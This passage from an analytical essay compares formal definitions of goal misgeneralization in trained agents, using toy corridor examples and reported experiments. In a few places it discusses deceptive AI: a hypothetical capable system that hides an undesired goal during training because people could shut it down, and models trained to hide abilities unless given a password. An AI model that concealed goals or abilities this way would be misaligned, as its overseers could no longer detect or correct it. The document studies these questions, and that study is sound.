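Each step to the right favours the agent mixture by a factor of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. But because the observer doesn't know which cell is the goal, the prior is spread over all the candidates, which reduces the evidence for the agent mixture by a factor of 20 in the long corridor and 6 in the seven-cell one. In the seven-cell corridor, three steps give a factor of only 6.9, which barely exceeds 6. In the five-cell corridor, the walk is too short to offset the reduction, so the same right-walker is classified as a device. MacDermott and colleagues similarly observe that their measure can reach higher values in larger decision problems, because there is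 more opportunity to see evidence of a goal.

The last row is the ditherer, which Hubinger's definitions count as perfectly capable of pursuing an odd objective. The agents-and-devices definition classifies its behaviour as a breakdown because no goal on the list explains its moves. This improvement comes from limiting the list of objectives. An observer who added "make exactly these moves" with enough weight would again count the ditherer as capable.

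The list of devices matters just as much. A wind-up toy that always goes right is an obvious device, yet the calculation above leaves it out. Suppose each device has its own fixed probability $p$ of stepping right, and the observer considers every value of $p$ equally likely. Ten steps right then have a probability of

$$\int_0^1 p^{10}\,dp = \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 0.091$$

under the device mixture. This is also what the formula that Orseau and colleagues used for their devices gives when there are two possible moves and one kind of situation. It beats 0.030, and the probability that the right-walker is an agent drops from 0.97 to about 0.25. Watching for longer doesn't help, because in every corridor of this kind, from two steps upwards, the richer device mixture predicts the walk better than the agent mixture does.

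The observer can also handle the error rate in more than one way. If the observer averages over every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, as Orseau and colleagues do, the agent mixture gives the ten steps a probability of 0.05. Ten elevenths of that probability comes from agents whose goal is on the left and who get nearly every step wrong. This matters less in a grid with four moves, because an agent's mistakes are spread over three directions.

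The two observers who disagreed about the right-walker can both use this method and still disagree. Their dispute is now specifically about whether to allow biased devices, which Definition 2.1 doesn't settle.

Orseau and colleagues looked for a less arbitrary list of devices. One candidate includes every device that a computer program could describe and halves a device's weight for each extra bit in its program. But some of these programs work out what an agent would do and then do it. The penalty for describing an agent as a device therefore never exceeds a fixed amount, however long the trajectory is, so the evidence for an agent can't grow without limit. Another candidate also penalizes programs that take a long time to run. The agents' planning time isn't penalized, though, so nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest lowering the agents' prior weights to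 compensate, which is reasonable, but somebody still has to decide by how much.

### The check in a gridworld

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20 by 20 grid with four possible moves. An agent's objective was either to reach a particular accessible square or to reach the true goal wherever it was, and they treated all these objectives as equally likely. They assumed that agents made mistakes at an unknown rate and averaged over that rate. A device was a table that assigned a move to each kind of cell it could face (empty, wall, start or goal). All tables were equally likely, and devices also made random mistakes.

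They then generated four types of trajectory from a usual start square $s$, a usual goal square $g$, and random start and goal squares redrawn for each run. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Type | How the trajectory was made | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Shortest path from a random start to $g$, which is the true goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
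| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path from a random start to $g$, although the true goal is elsewhere | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 50 random moves from a random start, but if it meets the path from $s$ to $g$ it follows that path to $g$ | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest path from a random start to the true goal, which is at a random square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The results fit the definition. The misgeneralizing trajectories are about eight million times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The capability failures, which imitate a policy that has memorized one path and fails elsewhere, are classified as devices. The robust policy is as clearly an agent as the misgeneralizing one, so only reward distinguishes them.

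The test is fairly easy, though, because the trajectories came from hand-written rules rather than trained networks, and the method had to tell shortest paths from mostly random moves. The device column also looks weak. Assigning equal probability to four moves scores $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$ per step, or 20.8 over 15 steps and 69.3 over 50. The table gives almost exactly these values for the in-distribution and capability-failure trajectories, which suggests that the devices predicted the moves no better than chance. The four types also leave out devices that look purposeful, such as the object that turned at walls in the 2018 experiments or the right-walker in the corridor, which are the cases observers argue about.

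### Taking the wording literally

Some wording in Definition 2.1 is ambiguous, including "on average". Suppose a walker goes ten steps right in half of its walks and dithers in the other half. The average probability of its walks is about 0.015 under the agent mixture and 0.001 under the device mixture with random steps, so the walker counts as goal-directed. Averaging the logarithms instead, which is the usual way to score predictions, gives about −9.4 for the agent mixture and −6.9 for the device mixture, so the walker does not count as goal-directed.

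The comparison also treats each trajectory separately and allows a new goal each time. A walker that tosses a coin before each walk to decide which end to walk to counts as goal-directed, although it has no lasting goal, because each walk has a probability of 0.030 under the agent hypothesis and 0.001 under the device hypothesis. Treating trajectories separately also discards evidence. If a walker heads for cell 15 from both cell 11 and cell 19, a single goal explains both walks, but a device with a fixed bias does not. Each walk alone is just four steps in one direction, which a biased device explains well.

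"Low" reward is also hard to define. In Keys and Chests, another game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, the agent collects keys, uses them to open chests, and gets a reward for each chest. They trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys and tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. In testing, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally, it also got distracted by the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the run trying to collect them, which clearly lowers the reward. But if the agent collects every key and still opens all the chests, it has only lost time. That lowers the reward only if later rewards count for less, and the definition doesn't specify whether they should.

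### The right goal in a harder level

Just before the formal definition, Langosco and colleagues informally describe goal misgeneralization as an agent getting low reward because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a reward $R' \neq R$, where $R$ is the intended objective. Definition 2.1 requires low reward and includes a test for whether the agent is pursuing a goal, but it does not require that goal to differ from $R$.

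Under Definition 2.1, an agent can misgeneralize its goal even when its goal is exactly what its designers wanted. For example, a CoinRun agent that seeks coins might meet a gap at test time that is wider than any it has learned to jump, run towards the coin, and fall in. It meets the definition because it gets no reward and "it was trying to reach the coin" predicts its moves much better than any simple rule. But it lacks only the ability to jump far enough, so its designers should train on wider gaps, while the designers of the original CoinRun agent should vary the position of the coin.

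For a numerical example, suppose the corridor extends to cell 31 and the coin is there. The walker has twenty moves, enough to reach the coin, but its spring runs down after ten and it stops in cell 21. If the goal is equally likely to be any of the 30 other cells, eleven of them (21 to 31) are consistent with ten steps to the right. The agent mixture gives the walk a probability of about 0.22, against 0.001 for the device mixture. The reward is also zero, so the walker counts as a clear case of goal misgeneralization under this definition.

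As a repair, the observer could check whether the most probable objective in the posterior is the intended one, but this walk alone isn't enough to tell. Each of the eleven cells, including the coin's, has a posterior probability of about 0.09, so the observer would be about 91% sure that the walker wanted something else. More varied tests help. If the corridor is extended to the left instead, with the coin at its far left end, and the walker takes ten steps left, no fixed cell explains both walks. Under the objective "the coin, wherever it is", the two walks together have a probability of $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. This works only if the coin-seeking objective is on the list, as it was in the gridworld, and if the observer combines the trajectories before judging. Definition 2.1 doesn't require either condition.

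A locked gate between cells 18 and 19, with the coin back in cell 21, is harder to deal with. A coin-seeking walker that doesn't know about the gate takes seven steps right and stops against it. In the gridworld experiments of 2018, the agents on the list planned with full knowledge of the map, so an agent that wants a cell it can't reach has no reason to prefer one move to another. Its objective can at best predict a random walk, which gives the seven steps a probability of 1/128. The objective "reach cell 18" gives them $0.95^7$, or about 0.70, so the posterior favours cell 18 by almost 90 to 1. The observer would conclude that the walker had the wrong goal, when it only didn't know about the gate. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a related problem, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every strategy is then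 equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering about. The paper attributes the problem to behavioural measures that don't distinguish being directed towards a goal from being able to reach it.

Orseau and colleagues' general framework also allows agents with an imperfect model of their environment, so an observer could add an agent that wants the coin and believes the gate is open. This agent would fit the walk as well as "reach cell 18" does, and the choice between them would depend on the priors. Hubinger's definitions have the same difficulty in distinguishing a mistaken planner from an odd preference.

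The condition $R' \neq R$ is also too weak, because doubling every reward gives a different function but the same preferences among policies. Langosco and colleagues cite a distinction by Amin and Singh. Some reward functions can't be told apart because they rank all policies alike. Others can't be told apart only because nobody has yet observed the agent in a situation where they make different behaviour optimal. Only the second kind of difference matters for goal misgeneralization, so the definition would have to require that the agent's probable objective and $R$ make different behaviour optimal somewhere in the test environment.

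Langosco and colleagues' conference slides describe the policy as capable as well as goal-directed, a condition missing from the printed definition. Requiring ability should exclude the walker whose spring runs down, and Shah and colleagues made retained ability the centre of their own definition. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures how well its trained policies do on the proxy goal when their true reward is low, to make sure that they are pursuing the proxy and haven't become incapable. A coin-seeking agent at the bottom of a gap would score badly on both the proxy goal and the true reward.

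### Limits that the definition's authors accept

Langosco and colleagues call their definition "practically limited" because choosing a useful prior over objectives is generally hard and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. The most faithful model of an agent pursuing $R$ would be a network trained on $R$, but they note that nobody can compute the resulting probabilities in practice. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, because a system made up of several agents doesn't fit naturally into either category.

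As a result, they never applied the definition to CoinRun. They instead proposed a behavioral objective, "move right", and supported it with experiments such as the one with the permeable wall. They considered it enough to show that a plausible proxy existed, even if other objectives might explain the same behaviour. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that Orseau and colleagues also tested their method only in small gridworlds.

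Later experimenters have mostly worked with the informal version. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, cite Langosco and colleagues for a definition in which the policy scored highly in training, scores low at test, and appears to pursue a goal $G' \neq G$. This restores two conditions that Definition 2.1 omits, good training performance and a different goal. In their maze experiments, they measure capability by the training reward and generalization by the test reward, and compute no mixtures. A mouse that went after the cheese but got stuck in an unusually difficult maze would score the same on both measures as one that ignored the cheese and ran to the corner.

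## Retained abilities put to another task: the definition by Shah and colleagues

The mouse that ran to the corner already knows how to get through mazes, so it could probably learn to fetch the cheese with a little retraining. The mouse that got stuck has to become better at mazes. Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind made this difference part of their 2022 definition, under which a system misgeneralizes its goal only if it could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation but competently did something else.

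### From scoring function to test goal

Shah and colleagues start from the standard picture of learning from data, in which the designers want a function $f^*: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ that maps inputs to outputs. An image classifier maps pictures to labels, and a game-playing agent maps its observations so far to moves. Each setting $\theta$ of the network's parameters gives a function $f_\theta$, and the learning algorithm searches for a setting that does well on a scoring function $s(f_\theta, \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$. Misgeneralization can happen when two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one the algorithm finds depends on its inductive biases and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

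This covers every kind of bad generalization. Three further definitions narrow it down:

- A model is *capable* of a task $X$ in a setting $Y$ if people can quickly tune it to perform $X$ well in $Y$, relative to learning $X$ from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording its prompt or training it further on a small amount of data.
- A model's behaviour in $Y$ is *consistent with a goal* to perform $X$ if it already performs $X$ well in $Y$, without any tuning.
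- A *train goal* is a goal consistent with its behaviour in the training setting, and a *test goal* is one consistent with its behaviour in the test setting.

Write $C(Y)$ for the tasks a model is capable of in $Y$, $G(Y)$ for the goals consistent with its behaviour there, and $X^*$ for the intended goal, which the scoring function supplies. Goal misgeneralization then occurs if

$$X^* \in C(Y_{\text{test}}), \qquad X^* \notin G(Y_{\text{test}}), \qquad G(Y_{\text{test}}) \neq \varnothing.$$

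The model could do what its designers wanted, it doesn't, and it does something else well.

A "goal" here is only a task that the model performs well. Shah and colleagues say they were inspired by Dennett's intentional stance, and that the model need not represent a goal internally or have a "desire" to pursue it. Orseau and colleagues started from the same idea, but they compared the goal-based explanation of behaviour with a mechanical one. Shah and colleagues make no such comparison, so a wind-up toy that reliably reaches a certain spot has the goal of reaching it. Only the requirement of ability could exclude the toy.

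### Ability in the corridor

When the coin is in cell 1 at test, the right-walker in the corridor gets no reward but performs the task "reach cell 21" perfectly. Its failure would count as goal misgeneralization if it were also capable of reaching the coin, which would require learning to go left. A fresh walker that starts out moving at random has to learn the same thing, and nothing the right-walker learned in training helps it learn this faster. Tuning it is therefore not quick relative to learning from scratch, so its failure doesn't count. This seems the right verdict for something with so little skill.

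If a locked door separates each pair of neighbouring cells and every door has the same four-digit code, a walker that learned to reach cell 21 has also learned the code. An untrained walker working through the 10,000 possible codes needs about 5,000 tries on average. When the coin is in cell 1, the trained walker only has to learn to turn round. It is capable of the intended goal but goes to cell 21 instead, so this is a case of goal misgeneralization.

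The ability requirement also corrects an error in Definition 2.1, which counted the walker as having misgeneralized its goal when the coin was in cell 31 and the walker's spring ran down in cell 21. Retraining cannot lengthen the spring, so under Shah and colleagues' definition this is a capability failure. They present the requirement as the main way their definition is more precise than the one based on agents and devices.

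The CoinRun agent that falls into an unusually wide gap on its way to the coin is a less clear case. If the game's physics make the jump impossible, the agent isn't capable of reaching the coin. But if a little extra training would teach it to jump further, it counts as capable, because the requirement only rules out abilities that are hard to acquire. Since the agent also performs "run towards the coin as far as the gap" very well, the definition counts it as misgeneralizing its goal, even though it was trying to get the coin.

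### Systems without rewards or actions

None of these definitions involves reinforcement learning, so they apply to any learning system. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight using weights for cost, number of stops and flying at night, and searches for weights that reproduce Alice's past choices. Her true weights are $[-1, -5, -3]$. In both training examples she picks the only non-stop flight on offer, and the weights $[1, -5, 2]$ predict those choices just as well. An assistant that happens to find those weights behaves as if Alice liked expensive night flights, and on the test list it books the flight that is worst for her.

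In this example, Shah and colleagues define quick tuning exactly, as changing the three weights directly. The assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because its weights could be set to $[1, 0, 0]$. It isn't capable of choosing the option with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that. It is capable of the intended goal, because someone could enter Alice's own weights, so its mistake is goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues call the general question of what quick tuning can achieve "thorny".

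Shah and colleagues also allow that a classifier can misgeneralize its goal. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a network to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which the wolves were always in snow, and it went on to label any animal in snow a wolf. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a misgeneralized goal to detect snow. This widens the concept considerably, since Koch and colleagues had treated the similar case of cows on a beach as an ordinary failure. The classifier does detect snow competently, but calling that a goal adds little to the older description, that the network relied on a spurious correlation.

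### Three examples

Shah and colleagues chose their examples by three desiderata: *misgeneralization* (good behaviour in training, bad in deployment), *robust capabilities* (abilities visibly kept in deployment) and *attributable goal* (a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task). These differ slightly from the formal definition, which doesn't mention performance in training or non-triviality. The desiderata also rely on visible skill instead of a tuning experiment.

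**The anti-expert.** The agent that followed its partner round the coloured spheres came from other researchers' work on how agents learn from one another, and it was not built to misgeneralize. It had to visit five target locations in a randomly chosen order, in a world 32 metres square with obstacles. It earned a reward for visiting the correct next location and a penalty for visiting an incorrect one, and it could observe its past reward. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present and could vanish partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order after it had gone. The agent was not directly rewarded for following, but it was also trained to predict the partner's relative position.

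At test, the partner stayed throughout and was either an expert, a random mover or an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong location next. Over 100 runs with each kind of partner, the agent kept following, although it could have noticed the anti-expert's penalties and explored for itself. In the comparison test, where the agent's view was flipped, it lost its skill as well.

The example fits the desiderata better than it fits the definition. Shah and colleagues list two abilities for the agent, crossing the terrain and imitating another agent. When its partner is an anti-expert, the agent must also work out the order by trial and error to reach the rewarding locations. A partner sometimes showed the agent the order during training, so it is unclear how well the agent had learned to explore on its own, and the paper reports no tuning experiment that would settle this.

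**Monster Gridworld.** Shah and colleagues built this environment themselves. On a 14 by 14 grid, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing. When a monster collides with a shielded agent, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

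Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on short episodes can do well by always preferring shields. After that, the agents have often destroyed every monster, which makes shields useless. The agents trained on 25 steps kept gathering them anyway and collected fewer apples than the agents trained on 200. Agents trained on 100 steps had seen levels without monsters and behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. The short episodes did contain the information needed to tell the goals apart, since the agents got points for apples and never for shields, but pursuing the wrong goal lost them too little reward for training to correct it.

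The 25-step agents collected more apples and fewer shields than an agent with a pure preference for shields would have, so they were not near-optimal at gathering shields. The paper describes their goal as "collect apples and shields", but how well they pursued it depends on how many apples a shield is worth to them. An observer can only infer that value from the same behaviour, so the agents will always appear to pursue the inferred goal well.

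The third example involves no reinforcement learning and no change to the network's parameters. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples. In each, a computer evaluates an expression such as $x + y - 3$ by asking a user for the value of each unknown and then giving the answer. Every expression in these examples had exactly two unknowns. At test, the expressions had between zero and three unknowns, and the researchers measured how likely the model was to continue with a question or an answer, over 100 random prompts for each number of unknowns.

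The model asked the right number of questions when an expression had one or three unknowns, but it asked an unnecessary question when there were none. Given $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user replied 6, although the prompt's opening lines had described a computer that gives the value once it knows all the variables. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering.

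This is their clearest case of retained ability, because the model does the sum correctly one turn later. However, the ten worked examples in the prompt are the training data, and rewording a prompt is also one way to tune a model. Adding an eleventh example with no unknowns could therefore be described as either more varied training or quick tuning.

### How much tuning is quick?

Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional and hope for better ones. They took the idea from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the code-writing model Codex. Chen and colleagues gave the model three worked examples before each of 158 programming problems. It wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing the model to write correct code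 helped only a little. They concluded that Codex was capable of writing better code than it did.

Chen and colleagues call a model misaligned if it gives an output the user doesn't want, could have given the wanted output, and could distinguish the situations in which the user wants one output from those in which the user wants the other. Shah and colleagues drop the last condition. In the corridor, suppose a walker knows the door code but can't see the coin. If the coin is always in cell 1 at test, a little tuning makes the walker go left, so it is capable of the intended goal and counts as a case of goal misgeneralization, even though it could never have known where the coin was. Restoring the condition excludes this case. The CoinRun agent does see the screen, but Shah and colleagues found that it earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it wasn't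 using what it saw.

Researchers have since tried to put a number on the effort of tuning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure it by the length of a computer program that has access to the model's parameters $\theta$. The conditional complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$ is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\},$$

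and a model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to the task if this is at most $b$ bits. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the parameters, so the measure puts different kinds of tuning on one scale. In their experiments, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough to bring the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo3 to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics problems. Reaching 78.4% took about 151 kilobytes.

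Whether Olmo3 can "quickly" do well at these problems therefore depends on the choice of $b$ and $\delta$, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose them. In their measure, the counterpart to "relative to learning from scratch" is $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, the number of bits that having the model saves. They couldn't calculate this difference because that would require the shortest program that solves the task without any trained model. Even the conditional complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is uncomputable, so their figures for it are upper bounds.

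Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a quantity that is easier to compute. It measures the information a model absorbs in tuning by adding up how much worse it predicts each training example, just before learning from it, than the finished model predicts new examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right].$$

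Here $\ell$ is the prediction error in bits and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average error. Suppose the walkers learn a direction or a code perfectly from one demonstration. A fresh walker gives "left" a probability of 1/2, an error of 1 bit, and the correct door code a probability of 1/10,000, an error of 13.3 bits. The right-walker already knows the code, and if it gives "left" a probability of 1%, its error is 6.6 bits. It therefore needs less than half as much information as the fresh walker when there are doors and more than six times as much when there are none, which matches the earlier verdicts.

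But if the right-walker gives "left" a probability of one in a million, getting it to go left takes 19.9 bits, and it looks less capable than a fresh walker even though it has learned the code. A strong habit of pursuing the wrong goal therefore counts as a lack of ability, which is a problem for a definition meant to identify such habits. The result also depends on the training method, as Donoway and colleagues make explicit.

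There is some evidence that the boundary is sharper in practice. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same quantity, reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to comparable performance, in many cases a few bits from one example. If that holds widely, the exact threshold for "quick" will rarely matter. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found a more gradual relationship. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic curve fits the relationship, so there is no obvious step at which bringing out an ability turns into teaching it. Both results are about language models, whereas most standard examples of goal misgeneralization are small game-playing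 networks.

Whether an ability counts as present can depend on the kind of tuning as well as the amount. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the network's internal activity) brings it out, and as absent if it takes explicit training. Shah and colleagues would count an ability that emerges after brief training as present, so the two definitions can disagree about the same model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Putting a few examples in the prompt sometimes failed to bring out the ability, while fine-tuning on a few samples usually recovered it. A finding that a model lacks an ability is also less secure than a finding that it has one. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*,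 note that people have sometimes found latent abilities long after a model's release.

Positive verdicts can be wrong too, because tuning may produce success without the ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the example of instructing a language model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asking it for 23 + 34. The answer is correct but isn't evidence that the model can add. In the corridor, tuning with the coin always in cell 1 would teach a walker to go left rather than to seek the coin. A better test would tune the walker with the coin in a few cells and then place the coin in others. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) applies similar reasoning to language models. If a few dozen or a few hundred examples improve a model's answers to unrelated new questions, the best explanation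 is that it already had the knowledge.

Harding and Sharadin propose a crude definition, on which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This is close to what the ability requirement is for, since a system that has misgeneralized its goal could do the right thing but isn't trying to. Their definition needs an independent account of trying, though, and Shah and colleagues offer tuning as a substitute.

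### Which tasks count as goals

If any task counts, every behaviour is consistent with some goal. The random walker in the corridor, for example, always succeeds at making ten moves. The third desideratum therefore requires a non-trivial task, but Shah and colleagues don't define "non-trivial". One could measure how trivial a task is by how often random behaviour succeeds at it. A random walker reaches cell 21 once in 1,024 walks, but it ends in its starting cell in 252 of them, or about a quarter. By this measure, the ditherer's task of finishing where it started is fairly trivial. But making exactly the ditherer's moves is as hard for a random walker as reaching cell 21, so that task counts as non-trivial, and the ditherer does it perfectly. This is a version of the argument that every policy is optimal for some reward.

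The agent with the upside-down view raises the same difficulty. It got stuck near the top of the map, so it performed the task "go to the top and stay there" rather well. The definition would exclude this agent if it required the misgeneralized goal to be a train goal as well as a test goal, as it is in all five of the paper's main examples, because the agent toured the spheres in training. The requirement would also exclude the ditherer, which walked right in training. An observer could still get around it with a goal such as "go right if the coin is on the right, and otherwise dither". Excluding such goals takes a preference for simple tasks, which the observer has to supply.

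Several reasonable goals can also fit the same behaviour. The right-walker's test goals include reaching cell 21, moving right and getting away from the coin. This doesn't affect the yes-or-no verdict, because one suitable goal is enough. Shah and colleagues accept the consequence that a system has no unique goal and that its goals depend on the environment. Their definition therefore doesn't need to recover a single objective from behaviour, which was a serious problem for Hubinger's definition. However, the verdict isn't enough to predict what the system will do next. In a longer corridor, a walker with the goal of reaching cell 21 would stop there, while one with the goal of moving right would keep going.

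The definition also doesn't cover an unwanted goal that hasn't yet affected behaviour. Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical, very capable systems. One does its task as intended, while the other has an undesired goal but behaves identically throughout training because it knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly. If the second system continues to behave this way in the test setting, its behaviour is consistent with the intended goal, so by their definition it has not misgeneralized its goal until it acts on the undesired one.

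## Optimal for the wrong utility function: the decision-theoretic definitions

Shah and colleagues count any task a model performs well as one of its goals, and they let the observer judge what "well" means. Decision theory sets a stricter standard, under which pursuing a goal means maximizing the expected value of some utility function, a score over outcomes. By this standard, a system misgeneralizes its goal if its behaviour is optimal for the intended utility function in training but for a different one at test.

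Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, put this in two lines. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\mathcal{E}$ the training environments, $\mathcal{E}'$ the test environments, and $\pi^R$ a policy that maximizes the expected value of $R$. An agent with policy $\pi$ undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is a reward function $R'$ such that

$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}, \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

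The agent behaves like a maximizer of $R'$ everywhere, but like a maximizer of $R$ only in training. Unlike Langosco and colleagues' Definition 2.1, this definition requires good behaviour in training and a goal that differs from the intended one. However, Armstrong and colleagues give no measure for "≈" and put no limits on $R'$.

Their own experiment shows that "≈" has to be read loosely. They trained a CoinRun agent in the original way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, where it got the coin 59.13% of the time. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it 55.50% of the time, so most of the agent's coins probably just lay in its way. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. In another, it stayed on the left, short of some monsters, which earns no reward for reaching the right-hand end either, so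 the agent only roughly maximizes that goal.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried a remedy. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, used unrewarded images from 50 test environments to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one for getting the coin. An agent trained on the coin reward, which a person could select by comparing two pictures, got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that maximized the average of the two candidates got it in 65.42%. The experiment therefore compared two particular goals, although the definition allows any reward function as the alternative.

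### An influence diagram for the corridor

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) worked out the idea in more detail in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They asked whether developers can train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things the developers can't observe, and needed a definition of goal misgeneralization to explain how such training can fail.

The decision-theoretic definitions use *causal influence diagrams*, graphs whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Chance nodes represent facts about the environment, decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent scores. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before choosing.

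The 21-cell corridor needs only three nodes if the walker's ten moves count as one decision. The coin's cell $C$ is a chance node, the walk $D$ a decision node, and the score $U$ a utility node. Arrows run from $C$ to $D$, because the walker sees the coin, and from both $C$ and $D$ to $U$. A distribution shift is an *intervention*, written $\sigma$, that replaces the probabilities of some variables and leaves the others as they were. In training, $\sigma_{21}$ puts the coin in cell 21 with certainty, and at test $\sigma_1$ puts it in cell 1.

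Friedl and colleagues define an *agent* as a function $\Gamma$ that returns a policy for each intervention. An agent is *robustly capable* if its policy is optimal under every intervention. It is robustly capable on a set of distributions $\mathcal{S}$, with respect to a utility function $U$, if its policy is optimal for $U$ under every distribution in $\mathcal{S}$. Their example is a system that answers weather questions using a weather station's measurements. When a robustly capable system learns that the wind gauge has jammed at "no wind", it ignores the gauge and estimates the wind from the other readings or from how windy it usually is.

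### Ambiguity, divergence and Definition 9

Two more definitions describe how a rival utility function $\tilde{U}$ can relate to the training objective $U$.

- *Goal-environment ambiguity*: a training environment with distributions $\mathcal{S}$ is ambiguous between $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ if, under every $\sigma$ in $\mathcal{S}$, the same policies are optimal for both.
- *Substantial divergence*: $\tilde{U}$ substantially diverges from $U$ if there is some $\sigma$ under which every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ is *very suboptimal* for $U$. A policy $\pi$ is very suboptimal if $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \ll \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for $U$.

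In the corridor, let $U_{\text{coin}}$ give 1 for reaching the coin and $U_{21}$ give 1 for reaching cell 21. Under $\sigma_{21}$, a policy is optimal for both functions if it goes right ten times when the coin is in cell 21, regardless of what it would do if the coin were elsewhere. The training environment is therefore ambiguous between the two. Under $\sigma_1$, every policy that is optimal for $U_{21}$ goes right and scores 0 on $U_{\text{coin}}$, although a score of 1 is possible, so $U_{21}$ substantially diverges from $U_{\text{coin}}$.

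Under Definition 9, an agent trained with objective $U$ on distributions $\mathcal{S}$ goal misgeneralizes on new distributions $\tilde{\mathcal{S}}$ if:

1. it is robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$ with respect to $U$, and
2. it is robustly capable on $\tilde{\mathcal{S}}$ with respect to some other $\tilde{U}$, but its policies there are very suboptimal with respect to $U$.

Friedl and colleagues include robust capability in the second condition to rule out failures that are just a lack of ability. The right-walker meets both conditions. The random walker fails the first because it almost never reaches the coin even in training, and the coin-walker fails the second because it still reaches the coin in testing.

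A right-walker that can't see the coin also meets both conditions. The best policy under $\sigma_1$ is to go left, so continuing to go right is very suboptimal, even though nothing the walker can observe has changed. Judging the walker this way makes sense for an agent in Friedl and colleagues' sense, which returns a new policy for each shift, like the weather system that is told about the jammed gauge. But a trained network with fixed parameters has a single policy and usually isn't told about the shift.

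### Why training can return the wrong agent

Lemma 1 concerns a training method that might return any agent that is robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$ with respect to $U$. If the training environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde{U}$, the method might return an agent that goal misgeneralizes. The proof constructs one:

1. Because $\tilde{U}$ substantially diverges from $U$, there is a distribution $\tilde{\sigma}$ under which every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ is very suboptimal for $U$. It can't be in $\mathcal{S}$, where the same policies are optimal for both.
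2. Take an agent $\Gamma_M$ that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ under every distribution.
3. Under each distribution in $\mathcal{S}$, its policy is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ and so, by ambiguity, for $U$ as well. It is therefore one of the agents that training might return.
4. Under $\tilde{\sigma}$, it is still optimal for $\tilde{U}$ but very suboptimal for $U$, so it goal misgeneralizes.

In the corridor, $\tilde{\sigma}$ is $\sigma_1$ and $\Gamma_M$ is the right-walker, which scores the same as the coin-walker throughout training.

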